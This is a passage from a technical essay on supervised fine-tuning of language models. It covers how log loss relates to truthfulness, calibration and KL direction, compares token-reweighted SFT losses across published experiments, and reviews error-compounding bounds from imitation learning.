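| 0.15 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.78 |

By this measure, a model that gives the true answer 99% of the time is slightly worse than one that gives it 15% of the time. Almost all of the 99% model's loss comes from the demonstrations of B, each of which adds 4.6 nats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same figure for a 0.99 forecast that turns out wrong and recommends log loss where false confidence would be especially harmful. Here the 0.99 model is confident and right about the fact, but it mispredicts what the demonstrators will write.

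Trained networks divide their probability between contradictory answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued pretraining several models on biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as the person's university. In the last layers of GPT-2 XL, the entropy of the next-token prediction rose towards 1, while in a copy trained without the contradictions it fell towards 0. They infer that some of the probability had moved to competing answers.

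Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, pretrained transformers, using the same loss as fine-tuning, on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total probability it assigns to the correct solution and the possible false ones. When the errors followed one consistent rule and the solutions were equally long, the correct solution's share was 47% to 49% at all four model sizes, from 3.5 to 86 million parameters. When the errors were random, its share was 59% in the largest model.

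The exact minimiser for that corpus would be at 50% in both conditions. The loss has no term that favours correct solutions, so the extra nine points must come from what the network learns easily. Krestnikov's further experiments suggest that the cause is predictability, because the advantage vanished when a visible digit in the problem determined which error the corpus contained. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the correct solution still had 56% with one other consistent false rule.

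### What greedy decoding changes

If A and B are single tokens, greedy decoding from the minimiser always gives A, so every answer is true. Lowering the temperature has a weaker effect in the same direction. At a temperature of 0.5, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the original ones, and B's share falls from 30% to 16%.

*Transcendence* (2024) treats this as a majority vote among experts. A model that samples from the experts' combined distribution cannot beat the best expert, because its expected score is an average of theirs. Sampling at a low temperature can beat the best expert if the most probable answers are better than that expert's. Suppose each expert is wrong on 30% of questions, with the errors spread so that 70% of experts answer each question correctly. Greedy decoding is right every time and beats all of them. If 70% of the experts instead share a misconception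 about a question, greedy decoding always gives the false answer, whereas sampling still gives the true one 30% of the time. In Krestnikov's experiments with a consistent false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions in the corpus were false, and in 90% when 80% were.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, so its choice depends on how the demonstrators word their answers. Suppose 70% of them give answer A, split equally among seven wordings that each start with a different word, and the other 30% all give answer B in the same sentence. Each wording of A then has a probability of 10% and B has 30%, so greedy decoding picks B. Random errors can help the correct answer in the same way, because they spread the false probability over many answers, and the correct one can then come first without having a larger share. In Krestnikov's main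 experiment, the largest model solved 53% of test problems by greedy decoding after training with random errors, compared with 36% after training with a consistent false rule.

### When the model class does not contain the demonstrator

So far the model class has contained the demonstrator's distribution. Aboulalaâ treats the opposite as the general case for language models. Maximum likelihood then leads, with enough data and perfect optimisation, to the member of the class with the smallest forward divergence:

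$$\theta^\star=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_D(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Statisticians call this a projection, by analogy with the point on a plane nearest to a point outside it. The nearest member depends on the direction of the divergence. The forward direction weights each response by how often the demonstrator writes it. If 30% of demonstrators write B and the model gives B a probability of one in a million, B adds 4.1 nats to the loss, so the minimiser must give non-negligible probability to everything that demonstrators write with any frequency. Putting probability on other responses adds much less to the loss. Moving a tenth of the model's probability from demonstrated responses to ones that nobody wrote, while keeping the proportions among the demonstrated ones, adds only 0.105 nats. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry with hallucination.

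The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. According to *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025), the curve that minimises forward KL has the mean and variance of the whole distribution, so its centre can fall where there are hardly any data. Minimising the reverse divergence, from the model to the data, puts the curve on one peak and misses the other.

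A similar thing can happen with text. Suppose the airport is 8 kilometres away, which is about 5 miles. Demonstrators write "8 kilometres" 49% of the time and "5 miles" 49% of the time, and mix up the units in the remaining 2%. Suppose also that the model class is too simple to link the two words, so that it must choose the number and the unit independently. The best models in the two directions are very different:

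| Distribution | "8 kilometres" | "5 miles" | "8 miles" | "5 kilometres" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Best in forward KL | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Best in reverse KL | 95.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The forward minimiser gives probability to both correct answers, so it produces a false distance half the time, far more often than the demonstrators do. The reverse minimiser produces a false distance only about 5% of the time, but it almost never produces "5 miles". An equally good reverse solution keeps "5 miles" and almost never produces "8 kilometres". A transformer can choose the unit to suit the number, so it can avoid this mistake, but the same problem can arise wherever a network fails to learn how one part of a response depends on another.

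Reverse KL does not favour true answers either. In the 70/30 example, a model limited to a single answer would give A under reverse KL because A is more common, and it would give B if the proportions were reversed.

SFT uses forward KL partly because it is easy to estimate. It requires only samples of the demonstrator's text, whereas reverse KL requires the demonstrator's probability for text that the model writes (Sun; Li et al.). Developers can compute that probability when the demonstrator is another language model, which allowed NVIDIA to use reverse KL in the last stage of Nemotron 3.5. Li et al. add that for discrete tokens both directions lead to the same solution if developers estimate and optimise them properly. The direction matters when the model class doesn't include the demonstrator's distribution, when the objective has an extra term such as an entropy bonus, or when training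 stops early.

### A proper score for text, not for claims

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does so. The entropy-plus-KL decomposition proves that log loss is strictly proper. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses calculus to prove this for two outcomes. If an event has probability $a$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected penalty $-a\log q-(1-a)\log(1-q)$ has its only minimum at $q=a$.

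The Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probabilities, is also strictly proper, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Training on it would not make the ideal model in the 70/30 example more truthful, because the loss would still be lowest at 70%. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because any model that ranks A above B predicts 70% of the demonstrations correctly, whether it gives A a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. For text, log loss is more practical than the Brier score. As Aboulalaâ notes, log loss is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the observed outcome, whereas a Brier score for a whole response would require a sum over every possible response.

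Because the loss is strictly proper, an ideally trained model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among contexts where the model gives some token a probability of 0.7, that token comes next 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak property, since a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency is calibrated but, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, completely uninformative. The minimiser does better because it matches the demonstrator's distribution on each prompt.

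However, the probabilities are calibrated for the event "this token comes next", which Aboulalaâ distinguishes from "this assertion is true". Suppose that on half of the questions 70% of demonstrators give the true answer, and on the other half 70% repeat a misconception. The minimiser gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. This exactly matches how often demonstrators give that answer, but the answer is true on only half of the questions.

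The same limitation applies to confidence expressed in words. If demonstrators write "I am certain" in answers that are correct 60% of the time, a model that minimises the loss writes it as often as they do. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a separate loss, a version of the Brier score that is lowest when the model states the confidence level closest to its actual chance of being correct. Computing this loss requires a label for whether each answer was correct, which ordinary demonstrations do not include.

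When the reference answers are reliable, training on text can still produce useful confidence estimates. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. According to their theory, if a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its leading answers would reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should already have learned this correction. It can learn the correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

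The results of more than 650 evaluations largely fit the theory. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only SFT were better calibrated than the version with DPO, which does not use a proper loss. But base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, although their training loss was the same. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had expected poor calibration here because a model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard problem before doing the reasoning.

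## What each update does to the token probabilities

Ideal training, with unlimited data and a large enough network, ends at the demonstrator's distribution. An actual run starts from a pretrained model and takes a limited number of steps, so its result also depends on the gradient of the loss, which determines which tokens change the model most at each step. Several recent proposals for improving SFT keep the same demonstrations and change only each token's weight in the gradient.

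### The gradient on the logits

Let $y$ be the demonstrator's token at one position and $p_v$ the model's probability for token $v$. Inserting the softmax into the loss gives

$$\ell=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_{u\in V}e^{z_u}$$

The derivative of the first term is $-1$ for the observed token and 0 for every other. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is just $p_v$. Writing $\mathbf 1[v=y]$ for a number that is 1 when $v$ is the observed token and 0 otherwise,

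$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbf 1[v=y]$$

The gradient is therefore $p_y-1$ for the observed token and $p_v$ for every other token. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so it raises the observed token's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to $p_v$.

Take the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the demonstrator wrote the third token. One step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, has these effects:

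| Token | Probability before | Gradient | New logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Third (observed) | 0.09 | −0.91 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

The third token's probability more than triples. The second token's probability rises slightly although its logit falls, because the first token's logit falls further. The update raises the demonstrated token's logit more when the model gave that token a lower probability. If the demonstrator had written the first token, the same step would have raised its probability only from 0.67 to 0.77.

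Training changes the logits indirectly, by updating the model's parameters. The model uses the same parameters in every other context, so a large gradient at one token can change predictions elsewhere. The optimiser also rescales the gradients, so their original sizes are useful for comparing tokens but not for predicting the size of a step.

The gradient averaged over demonstrators is $p_v-p_D(v)$, which is zero when the model's probabilities match theirs. In the example where 70% of demonstrators give the true answer A and 30% give the false answer B, the model stops changing on average when it assigns A a probability of 70%. At that point, each demonstration of A raises A's logit by an amount proportional to 0.3, and each demonstration of B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.7. These changes cancel on average because A appears 70% of the time and B 30%. Neither the loss nor the gradient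 depends on whether the observed token is true.

### Losses that pull less on unexpected tokens

Any decreasing function $f$ of the observed token's probability can serve as a loss. By the chain rule, its logit gradient is the one above multiplied by $-f'(p_y)\,p_y$. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family with one adjustable number $\alpha$:

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

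Let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to the observed token. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the loss $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$ becomes $-\log p$, the ordinary NLL. At $\alpha=1$ it is $1-p$, usually written $-p$ because the constant has no effect on training. The loss multiplies the NLL gradient by $p^\alpha$, so the gradient on the observed token's logit has magnitude $p^\alpha(1-p)$.

| Probability of the observed token | Pull under $-\log p$ | Pull under $-p$ | Pull at $\alpha=10$ |
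|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | about $10^{-20}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

Under NLL, the gradient on the target token's logit is about ten times as large when the token's probability is 0.01 as when it is 0.9. Under $-p$, it is about a ninth as large. Under the more general loss $-p^\alpha$, the gradient is largest at a probability of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is 0.5 for $-p$ and 0.91 for $\alpha=10$.

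The choice of $\alpha$ also changes which distribution minimises the loss. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the minimiser is proportional to $p_D^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which is the demonstrators' distribution at a temperature of $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the 70/30 split becomes 84/16. For $\alpha \ge 1$, the minimiser puts all its probability on the demonstrators' most common token. An ideal model trained with $-p$ would always give answer A under ordinary sampling, much as an NLL model does under greedy decoding.

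### Where each loss does better

Li and colleagues compared the losses in three domains chosen for their different levels of prior knowledge, measured as the average probability that a model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This average was 0.76 to 0.81 for mathematics, 0.50 to 0.59 for medical reasoning, and 0.01 to 0.07 for figfont puzzles, in which the model has to read words drawn with keyboard characters.

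For mathematics, they fine-tuned four base models for one pass over 67,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath dataset. They also tried a thresholded NLL, which ignores every token with probability below 0.2. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before SFT | $-\log p$ | $-\log p$, only tokens with $p\ge0.2$ | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
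| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Ordinary SFT barely improved the two Qwen models, while each alternative added more than 16 points. Since the thresholded version did about as well as $-p$, the exact shape of the loss seems to matter less than leaving out the low-probability tokens.

The order reversed on the puzzles, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% exactly after training with NLL and none after training with $-p$. On a looser measure, string similarity, NLL raised the model's score from 45 to 82, while $-p$ lowered it to 10. On ten medical benchmarks, the average scores for the two losses differed by at most 1.7 points, with NLL ahead for three models and $-p$ for one.

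Li and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the model's prior. When a model has learned a subject well in pretraining, a demonstration token to which it assigns very low probability is often noise, such as an arbitrary choice of wording or a mistake, and a loss that nearly ignores such tokens protects what the model has learned. When the model has learned nothing about the task, almost every correct token has low probability, and $-p$ gives most of its weight to the few that don't. Other results are consistent with this explanation. In instruction tuning for seven languages with little pretraining data, including Wolof and Zulu, NLL scored higher for both models tested, with averages of 16.1 against 11.5 and 16.2 against 13.3. In general instruction tuning, judges preferred the $-p$ model's answers 41% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14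 billion. The learning rate also fell from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ across these sizes, so model size may not be the only cause of the trend.

The quality of the demonstrations matters as well as the prior. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 82% of which it already answered correctly. With the original labels, accuracy reached 95.0% under NLL and 93.4% under $-p$. After they corrupted some of the labels, it was 27.0% under NLL and 91.6% under $-p$. The model and its prior were the same in both cases. Their theorem on strong models also requires a high enough rate of wrong labels before $-p$ reduces the error faster than NLL. The better loss therefore depends on whether the prior or the demonstration is more often right where they disagree, and the average probability measures only how much they disagree.

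Experiments with other mathematical demonstrations gave similar results. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the NuminaMath solutions and found a similar advantage for $-p$, which scored 37.3 against 23.9 for NLL. When they used 15,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, NLL scored higher, 40.6 against 32.2. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, $-p$ scored much higher on both datasets, so better demonstrations don't always favour NLL. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that $-p$ was better for teaching simple reasoning traces but deteriorated as the traces became more complex, while NLL continued to benefit from them. They used the same optimiser settings for both losses, which could have favoured either.

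The large gains in mathematics have another possible cause. Li and colleagues sampled the mathematical answers at a temperature of 1.0, at which a model that spreads its probability widely makes many random errors over a long solution. Because $-p$ concentrates the distribution, it may raise the score without improving the model's most likely answer. The medical and puzzle tests used a temperature of zero, so the domains also differ in decoding method. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B supports this explanation. Training only on the 10% of tokens to which the base model gave the highest probability produced the best results, under both NLL and $-p$. These tokens have small gradients and can teach the model little new mathematics, but they can make it more confident in what it would already have written. Comparing the two losses at several temperatures would show how much of the gain depends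 on the sampling temperature.

### SFT written as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the $-p$ loss from a different direction. They started from the policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. It averages over responses that the model samples, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward:

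$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

SFT has no sampling and follows $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ for the demonstrated response $y^*$. One can nevertheless write this as an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

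We can check this by writing the expectation as a sum over all responses, with each term weighted by the response's probability. The indicator is zero for every response except $y^*$, whose probability cancels the denominator. In this form, SFT is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and an extra weight of $1/p$.

Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's weak generalisation to this weight, because it becomes very large when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability $p$ for that token and treats that factor as a constant during differentiation. The gradient of the new loss is $-p\,\nabla\log p = -\nabla p$, so the method is equivalent to using $-p$ as the loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially averaged 15.9 on five benchmarks. After training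 on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, it averaged 18.0 with ordinary SFT and 31.6 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

The identity is correct, but it does not show that the factor $1/p$ makes SFT gradients noisy or very large. If a response has a probability of one in a thousand, the rewritten version samples it on average once in a thousand draws and multiplies its gradient by a thousand, so the two factors cancel exactly. Real SFT has neither factor, so it avoids the fluctuations that such weights cause in reinforcement learning. The gradient on the logits does not explode either, because $1/p$ multiplies $\nabla p$, which shrinks in proportion to $p$. The gradient on a token's logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

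Wu and colleagues also tested the weight that their derivation produces, which is the probability of the whole response. It left the model at 15.8, slightly below its score before training. A response of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about $10^{-97}$, so multiplying by it removes nearly all of the training signal. Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward should have the same problem, since a model would almost never reproduce a long demonstration by chance. The weight $1/p$ allows SFT to teach text that the model would not have written. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead gave 17.2, below ordinary SFT. Only the token-level version brought the large improvement, and Wu and colleagues introduced it for numerical stability, not because the identity requires it.

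On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which removes the weight, lowered it to 30.1%. This is evidence against the weight being a general defect, since removing such a defect should help on most tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the method reinforcing the model's existing predictions, which is close to the explanation by prior strength. That explanation predicts where the method will fail, whereas the rewriting does not explain why the results differ between factual recall and mathematics.

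Wu and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after training. They found that SFT mainly raised the probabilities of unlikely training tokens, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised some probabilities and lowered others, so that more tokens ended up near the extremes. The tokens at the low extreme were largely punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Writers can often choose freely at these points, and a loss that is minimised by putting all the probability on the most common option will make the other options less likely.

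The rewriting also gives every demonstration a reward of 1, even if it is false or harmful. The stronger connection, that SFT on filtered demonstrations maximises a lower bound on expected reward, depends on the filter to separate good demonstrations from bad ones.

### Confident conflicts

A model may give the observed token a low probability because it is undecided or because it is nearly certain of another token. If the observed token has a probability of 0.05, for example, the remaining 0.95 may be split evenly among 19 other tokens or placed entirely on one. The pull on the observed token is the same in both cases, 0.95 under NLL and 0.0475 under $-p$. The entropy of the model's prediction differs, at 3.0 nats for the undecided model and 0.2 for the confident one.

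Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call a token with both low probability and low entropy a "confident conflict". For example, the model strongly predicts "ball" but the demonstration has "truncated icosahedron". They found a cluster of such tokens in SFT data but not in text the model had generated, and suspected that these tokens cause forgetting, the loss of other abilities during fine-tuning. When they tested this by masking the tokens in the lowest 15% of the data for both probability and entropy, the decline on general benchmarks nearly disappeared.

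This is good evidence that training on these tokens contributes to forgetting. It is weaker evidence for Diao and colleagues' claim that they are the main cause, because the comparison was with ordinary SFT, not with masking the same number of other tokens. Their theoretical explanation is that conflicts produce very large gradients, but the difference at the logits is modest. The gradient vector has length 1.34 for the confident model above and 0.97 for the undecided one, and for a given probability of the observed token, its length cannot vary by more than a factor of about 1.4. If conflicts do much more damage than that, the reason must lie deeper in the network, for example in how far the parameters have to move before a confident prediction changes.

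Masking discards the tokens, so Diao and colleagues propose a gradual version. They multiply each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most probable tokens, divided by its maximum of $\ln 20$. In the example, the weight is 1 for the undecided model and 0.07 for the confident one. They fine-tuned three instruction-trained models on 19,000 correct mathematical solutions by a larger model, and report the mean of three runs.

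| Model | Mathematics: before, SFT, entropy-weighted | General tests: before, SFT, entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3, 69.4, 69.3 | 81.1, 76.5, 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8, 66.5, 65.5 | 84.8, 81.6, 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B-0414 | 34.5, 40.1, 39.4 | 76.6, 70.6, 72.7 |

The entropy weight kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and avoided between a third and four fifths of the decline elsewhere. Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored 63.5, 55.3 and 36.4 on mathematics, worse than ordinary SFT for all three models. This is further evidence that the advantage of $-p$ depends on the model and the data.

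A harder mask removed the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, and reduced the mathematics score to 65.6. Diao and colleagues infer that confident conflicts contain something the model needs to learn. But that mask also removes tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the conflicts.

Entropy does not indicate whether the model or the demonstration is right when they conflict. If a model confidently predicts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a demonstration with "Canberra" is a confident conflict, and the method suppresses the correction just as it would suppress an error. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method protects confident mistakes and is unsuitable for updating facts.

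### How far to trust a token, and where the rest goes

Xie and colleagues bring these methods into one framework by asking which next-token distribution each update moves the model towards. For cross-entropy with a target distribution $Q$, the logit gradient is $p_v-Q_v$. For any other loss with logit gradient $g_v$, one can therefore define an implied target $Q_v=p_v-g_v$. Many SFT variants then take the form

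$$Q=\gamma\,\delta_y+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts all its probability on the observed token, $\gamma$ is the degree of trust in that token, and $\tilde\pi$ determines where the remaining probability goes.

| Method | Trust in the observed token | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 1 | none |
| $-p$ and Dynamic Fine-Tuning | $p$ | the model's current distribution |
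| The $\alpha$ family | $p^\alpha$ | the model's current distribution |
| Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning | normalised entropy | the model's current distribution |
| Label smoothing | $1-\lambda$ | equal shares for the whole vocabulary |
| SFT with a KL penalty | $1/(1+\lambda)$ | a fixed reference model |
| Distillation | 0 | a teacher model |

In the three-token example with the third token observed, ordinary SFT has the target (0, 0, 1). The loss $-p$ has the target (0.61, 0.22, 0.17), which is close to the model's current distribution of (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). This target gives the direction of a single update and moves with the model, so repeating the same demonstration often enough would still bring the token's probability towards 1. Label smoothing, which researchers use to reduce overconfidence, has a fixed target that gives the observed token a probability below 1.

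The other variants restrain the update in different ways. Proximal SFT stops pushing up the observed token once the ratio of its probability to that under an older copy of the model exceeds a set limit. Anchored SFT adds to the $-p$ loss a penalty for departing from the base model, which dominates when the observed token is unlikely. GEM, the loss that Li, Chen and colleagues designed to preserve diversity, doesn't quite fit the formula because it pushes down the alternatives in proportion to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution. Most of the push therefore falls on the most likely alternative, and less likely ones keep more of their probability.

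All the methods that vary the trust from token to token compute it from the model's own probabilities or their entropy, which contain no independent information about whether the token is true or useful. A teacher can supply some of that information. Xie and colleagues propose Target-SFT, which sets $\gamma=p$ and divides the remaining probability according to a blend of the model's and a teacher's probabilities. The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Target-SFT had the highest average score in all ten combinations of model and dataset that they tested. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the NuminaMath solutions, it scored 39.5, against 37.3 for $-p$ and 25.8 for ordinary distillation from the same teacher.

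On the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Target-SFT scored 49.5 and distillation 47.4, compared with 40.6 for ordinary SFT. Part of that difference may come from the decoding, because Xie and colleagues sampled from the first two models at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, but sampled from the others at 1.0.

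## What a low loss guarantees about text the model writes itself

Because of teacher forcing, the SFT loss measures predictions only after prefixes that the demonstrator wrote, whereas a model in use continues from its own tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model could predict well after correct prefixes but badly after its own first mistake, so a low loss on demonstrations might guarantee little about the text it generates. The classical analysis comes from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn to act from an expert's recorded behaviour, and gives only a weak guarantee. A more recent analysis of the log loss gives a stronger one, under conditions that language models only partly meet.

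### How errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a learner's shortfall from the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the learner may face situations that no demonstration covers and incur the maximum penalty at every remaining step, which adds at most $T$. Multiplying $T\varepsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound.

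In some problems, errors do accumulate this badly. One example is a chain of two-valued outputs, each computed from the one before, in which an error flips all later outputs until a second error flips them back. With an error rate of 1%, a model that always receives the correct previous output makes two mistakes on average in 200 predictions. If it uses its own outputs instead, it makes 76 on average, according to a formula by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues quote. The growth is only linear if the learner has a low error rate in the situations its own outputs lead to and the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps.

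Discussions of language models often use a simpler calculation. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token text is flawless with probability $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that autoregressive models were doomed to diverge. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and states that it assumes the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

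The second assumption makes a large difference. If a correct solution has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and the model has a 10% chance per token of repairing a wrong one, the chance that the solution is correct at the end settles at about 91% as the text gets longer. The chance that a 200-token text contains no mistakes is still 13%, but someone who only needs the final answer can tolerate a mistake that the model later corrects. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a formal version of the decay, also assuming that accumulated error never falls.

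The calculation also needs a definition of a wrong token. In the earlier example, where 70% of demonstrators open with "Yes" and 30% with "Certainly", a perfect imitator picks a different word from the one in a given demonstration 42% of the time, and none of these differences is an error. The formula also sets no fixed limit on length. The chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%.

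### A bound that does not depend on length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, treat each whole response as a single outcome. They measure the difference between two distributions over responses by the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2=2-2\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)\,Q(y)}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no response in common. Let $\Pi$ be a finite class of models that contains the demonstrator, and let $\hat p$ be the model in it with the lowest summed log loss on $n$ independent demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

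$$D_{\mathrm H}^2(\hat p,p_D)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the responses does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.0037 whether the responses have ten tokens or ten thousand.

Suppose a candidate $q$ is at squared distance $D^2$ from the demonstrator. Training can choose $q$ only if $q$ makes the demonstrations at least as probable as $p_D$ does, so the product of the $n$ factors $\sqrt{q(y_i\mid x_i)/p_D(y_i\mid x_i)}$ must be at least 1. Each factor has an expected value of at most $1-D^2/2$, so the expected value of the product is at most $(1-D^2/2)^n\le e^{-nD^2/2}$. The product is non-negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1 with probability at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. If $D^2$ exceeds the bound above, this probability is below $\delta/|\Pi|$. Summing over all such candidates, the probability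 that training chooses any of them is at most $\delta$.

This is compatible with the quadratic theorem. A model's first departure from anything the demonstrator would write always follows a prefix the demonstrator could have written, and the loss covers those prefixes. The text after the departure may be arbitrarily bad, but departures are rare if the model's distribution over whole responses is close to the demonstrator's. One factor of $T$ in the quadratic theorem comes from adding up the error rates of separate steps, whereas the new bound applies to the whole response at once. The other factor comes from letting the total reward vary by as much as $T$, and it disappears when that range is fixed, as with a single grade between 0 and 1 for each answer.

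If the demonstrator always gives the same response to a prompt, the bound on the shortfall in reward is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Responses in language vary, and the bound is then generally proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many demonstrations halve it instead of cutting it to a quarter. The bound also depends on the range of the reward. If an answer earns up to one point per sentence, the maximum reward grows with the answer's length, and when responses vary, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed level can grow with the square of the length in the worst case.

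The bound gives no useful number for a real network. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that $\log|\Pi|$ is about $9\times10^{10}$. With a million demonstrations, the bound is then about 177,000, although the squared distance can never exceed 2. Foster and colleagues also give versions for infinite classes that replace the count with a measure of complexity, but nobody has a tight value of it for a fine-tuned language model. The bound still shows that length alone need not make imitation harder, provided the class does not have to grow with length. A transformer helps because it uses the same parameters at every position.

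Foster and colleagues tested this by training networks to copy other networks on tasks of different lengths. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the copy fell short of the original by roughly the same amount at lengths from 50 to 500 steps. In the walking task, held-out log loss tracked the reward closely during training.

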